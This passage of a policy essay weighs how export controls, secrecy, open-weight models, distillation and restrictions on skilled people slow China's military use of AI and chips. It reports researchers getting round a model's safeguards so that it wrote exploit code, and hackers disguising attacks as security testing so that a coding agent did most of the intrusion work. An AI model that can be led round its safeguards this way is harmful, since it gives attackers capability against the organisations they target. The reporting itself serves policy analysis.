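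The early nuclear programmes offer some evidence that a state is slowed by a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that written designs don't convey. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still took four years to test a copy. Britain employed scientists who had worked on the American bomb but did not test its own until 1952. Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so missing skill explains only part of the delay. Both succeeded within a few years, which suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a capable state but does not stop it.

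The delay from losing experts may depend on when they are lost. Wellerstein (2012), in *Assassination as Non-Proliferation*, speculates that the Manhattan Project would have missed August 1945 if it had lost Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence in 1943 or 1944. In 1941 others could probably have taken their places, and by July 1945 the work was almost done.

Someone with a bomb design still has to build the bomb, but a trained model is already the finished product, and anyone with its weights needs only computers to run it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument therefore applies much more to training a model than to using one.

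Training a large model takes practical skill. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Engineers who have dealt with such failures know things that no paper fully explains. But engineers can practise on small models and try again the next day, which a bomb designer cannot do. Several Chinese companies have already trained large models, so outsiders can no longer keep this skill from China.

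Chipmaking resembles bomb design more closely. Intel had a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new factory reproduced the details of an existing one, because engineers could not be sure which details affected the result. Although TSMC owned all the relevant know-how, in 2023 it postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025. It blamed a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan.

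### Published and secret methods

US export rules generally do not cover published information. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a comparable failure in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. The methods spread through academic papers and free software, and the government had largely abandoned the restrictions by 2000.

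Companies can keep their methods secret, but not for long. In September 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a preview of its o1 model, which was much better at mathematics than OpenAI's earlier models because it worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many tests, and described its training method in a paper that other companies could read. If DeepSeek started only after seeing o1, secrecy gained OpenAI four months.

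### Closed weights and open ones

BIS first tried to control model weights in January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered the weights of closed models, whose developers do not release them, if the models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that it also covered some weights produced abroad. BIS also warned American cloud companies to be careful when training a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm. The rule did not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

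The weights control never had a practical effect, because BIS gave up enforcing the whole rule in May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. Woodward and Rogoyski say the Trump administration rescinded the rule that month. But according to Morrison Foerster, BIS formally removed it, including the entry for model weights, only on 19 November 2026, in a rule that also restricted rented chips.

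Enforcing the licensing rule would probably have made little difference to the PLA. No American company was offering to sell the PLA its best weights, and the rule would not have stopped theft. A company's own security matters more, because weights are easy to copy once someone has access to them. DeepSeek's V3, at 671 gigabytes, would take about an hour and a half to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second.

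Chinese users have little need to steal model weights when good ones are free. Besides the PLA requests for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen described earlier, McFaul and Bresnick found that in March 2025 a unit in Anhui sought a cyber range (a practice network for hackers) that would use DeepSeek and similar models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

Some of the model weights that anyone can download are American. The laboratory that requested sixteen H100s planned to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters. This was almost certainly a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's answers, since R1 itself is nearly ten times as large. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Science had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta's terms forbade this, but Meta had no way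 to recall the weights.

### How far open models trail

A military that relies on open-weight models is at a disadvantage only as far as those models lag behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months. That December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated it at four to eight months. These estimates depend on which tests the researchers count, and developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests.

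Hacking tests are closer to military use. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table shows the results as Woodward and Rogoyski report them.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
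| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete a little over half of a simulated attack on a company, and that none had finished it. Four months later, Kimi K3 got just over halfway on average in its network simulation, and finished once. If the two simulations were equally hard, Kimi K3 was no more than about four months behind the best public models on this task. The gap in exploiting software flaws looks wider, but the results don't show how long it will take to close.

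The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. An ordinary customer would face those safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. For a military hacker choosing between a closed model and Kimi K3, the practical gap is therefore smaller than the gap in the table.

Running Kimi K3 still requires hardware. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each, so a copy would fit on three servers with eight H200s each. Any military that can get chips at all could easily get that many.

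### The licence requirement on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government tried to control access to a model already in use. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

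On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

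Two weeks later the department allowed a group of trusted American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, although The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that the department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day, 19 days after the order, but access to Mythos remained limited to approved organisations.

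The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique made the model identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, every model it tried could write that code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the danger. But if its tests are right, a Chinese model could have given a Chinese hacker everything that the order withheld.

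Another motive may have been officials' fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report of this fear. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, but the order treated access to a model as an export. The order also applied worldwide, although one of the two provisions it cited concerned military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

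Although Anthropic already barred users in China, in September 2025 it detected a hacking campaign that used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, and it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers disguised the attacks as security testing and had the model do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. They broke into only a few of their targets, and had to check the results by hand because the model sometimes made them up.

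Cutting off access can also encourage other countries to build their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski compare Anthropic's models to GPS, which the United States could deny to others in a crisis. China built BeiDou and Europe built Galileo to avoid depending on GPS. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not rely on models that might be switched off overnight.

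### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to give the same answers. In its simplest form, the training adjusts the student to minimise

−[log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y₂ | x₂) + …]

where the x's are the questions, the y's are the teacher's answers, and p is the probability that the student would give that answer. The developer never needs to see the teacher's weights.

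DeepSeek showed how well this works in its R1 paper, using its own model, R1, as the teacher. It trained a small Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, by trial and error, which then solved 47 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 72.6 per cent when it was instead trained on examples produced with R1, and this training took less compute.

American companies say that Chinese ones have distilled their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though some were probably among the web pages it had collected. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

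Anthropic later told the US Senate that operators tied to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run 28.8 million conversations through nearly 25,000 such accounts, according to ComplianceHub's *BIS Export Settlements Hit a Weekly Cadence, From Lambda Research to Plexon*. That averages about 1,150 conversations per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few months. A company would therefore struggle to spot any one account by its volume. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens (the word fragments companies charge for) and cost $25 per million tokens, both invented figures, the whole collection would have cost about $720,000, far less than a frontier training run.

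Nobody outside the accusing companies has been able to check these claims. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the Chinese developers and have asked for government help against them. Even if the accounts existed, their number does not measure how much the Chinese models improved.

A company can make distillation harder by limiting what its model reveals. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passes some requests that look like distillation to a weaker model, whose answers are less useful for training a copy. Developers can also restrict who uses a new model at first. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the White House asked OpenAI to do this with GPT-5.6. This probably protects a model better than a licence requirement imposed after release, because people without access cannot collect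 its answers. But the protection lasts only while access stays restricted, and the company earns less during that time.

### Restrictions on skilled people

The October 2022 export controls also required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting Chinese factories that made advanced chips, such as flash memory with 128 or more layers. The term covered citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States. Within days, American equipment makers had pulled staff out of the Chinese memory company YMTC, and ASML had told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

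The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 Chinese chip companies, so the limits could have removed a lot of experience. But people can change jobs or nationality. The 2024 annual report of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC lists its founder, Gerald Yin, as a Chinese citizen, whereas earlier reports listed him as American. YMTC also continued to advance, and by early 2025 the research firm TechInsights had found one of its chips with about 270 layers on sale. Losing American engineers may have slowed YMTC, but BIS restricted its access to equipment at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

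Many of the most useful experts are not American. Liang Mong-song, who is from Taiwan, worked for TSMC and Samsung before joining SMIC, China's largest foundry, in 2017. South Korean prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that former Samsung employees had helped CXMT make advanced memory chips, and that one of them had copied hundreds of production steps by hand. If the allegations are true, CXMT wanted both the written recipe and people who knew how to follow it, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect. The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen are another example.

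The United States has tried before to stop weapons experts' knowledge from reaching other countries. According to Wellerstein, the Atomic Energy Commission began in 1951 to review trips to Europe by anyone who knew nuclear secrets, because it feared the Soviet Union might kidnap them. The government's treatment of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, backfired. Officials who suspected him of being a communist took away his security clearance in 1950 and kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966.

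AI researchers are harder to restrict because so many of them are Chinese. MacroPolo, a US think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those it ranked in the top fifth, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. But 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China, up from 11 per cent in 2019. America's lead therefore depended partly on Chinese researchers choosing to stay.

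Most leading Chinese AI researchers already in the United States have stayed, but fewer researchers are arriving from abroad. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's AI Index for an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States, including an 80 per cent fall in 2025 alone. If both figures are right, about half of the total fall came in 2025.

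China can also train experts without sending them abroad. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever been at an American institution. Visa bans aimed at Chinese students would not have affected most of these people, and may lead others to build their careers in China. Letting Chinese researchers live in the United States may be the most effective way to keep this expertise from the PLA.

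### What a military cannot download

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become too complex to copy from designs and spare parts alone, which suggests that a military will not catch up with its rival by copying. China had reportedly stolen large amounts of data on American stealth fighters, yet still struggled to build a good enough engine for its own. A finished AI model is easier to copy than an engine, but a weapon that uses AI also has sensors, radios and software that must work together.

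Military data are scarce as well. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI does well when it has plenty of relevant data and a clear aim, and that both are often missing in war. A Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone footage by the end of 2024, according to Reuters, and developers can use such footage to train models to recognise targets. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. It can film its own exercises or ask Russia for data, but neither source, nor a language model trained on the public internet, would show how American forces behave under attack.

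Testing also takes time. In 2022 and 2023 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, let AI fly a modified F-16 fighter, the X-62A. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, before and during mock combat against a human pilot. This is mixed evidence that the need for testing slows a programme. The AI needed many corrections that only flying revealed, but the team went from installing it to a mock dogfight in less than a year.

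Chinese experts also worry about these problems. Bresnick's earlier study *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles, whose authors complained about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. They may have exaggerated to get more funding. Few of these problems arise because foreigners have withheld something from the PLA, so export controls deserve little credit for any delay the problems cause. The United States can, however, protect its own test results and combat data, which are already secret.

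### From a lag in models to a delay in weapons

Getting a model late may not delay a weapons programme if other parts of the work take longer. Suppose a drone swarm needs 36 months of work on aircraft and radios, while adapting a language model to command it takes 12 months. The model then has to arrive by month 24. If it would have been available in month 10, a six-month lag pushes its arrival to month 16, which is still early enough. Developers can also start with an older model and replace it later, which temporarily reduces quality but keeps the programme on schedule.

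Cyber weapons have much less slack, because a better model can improve them almost at once. Withholding frontier models could delay them by about as long as open models lag behind closed ones, which current estimates put at three to eight months. Distillation and stolen access would shorten that delay. Withholding frontier models would probably cause almost no delay to a simple nuclear weapon or a drone that recognises vehicles.

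Withholding chipmaking skill can cause longer delays. TSMC expected to lose a year in Arizona even with its own experts available, so a Chinese factory that lost its foreign engineers and could not replace them could lose more. As with a chip ban, this would mostly delay China's AI companies, not its weapons laboratories.
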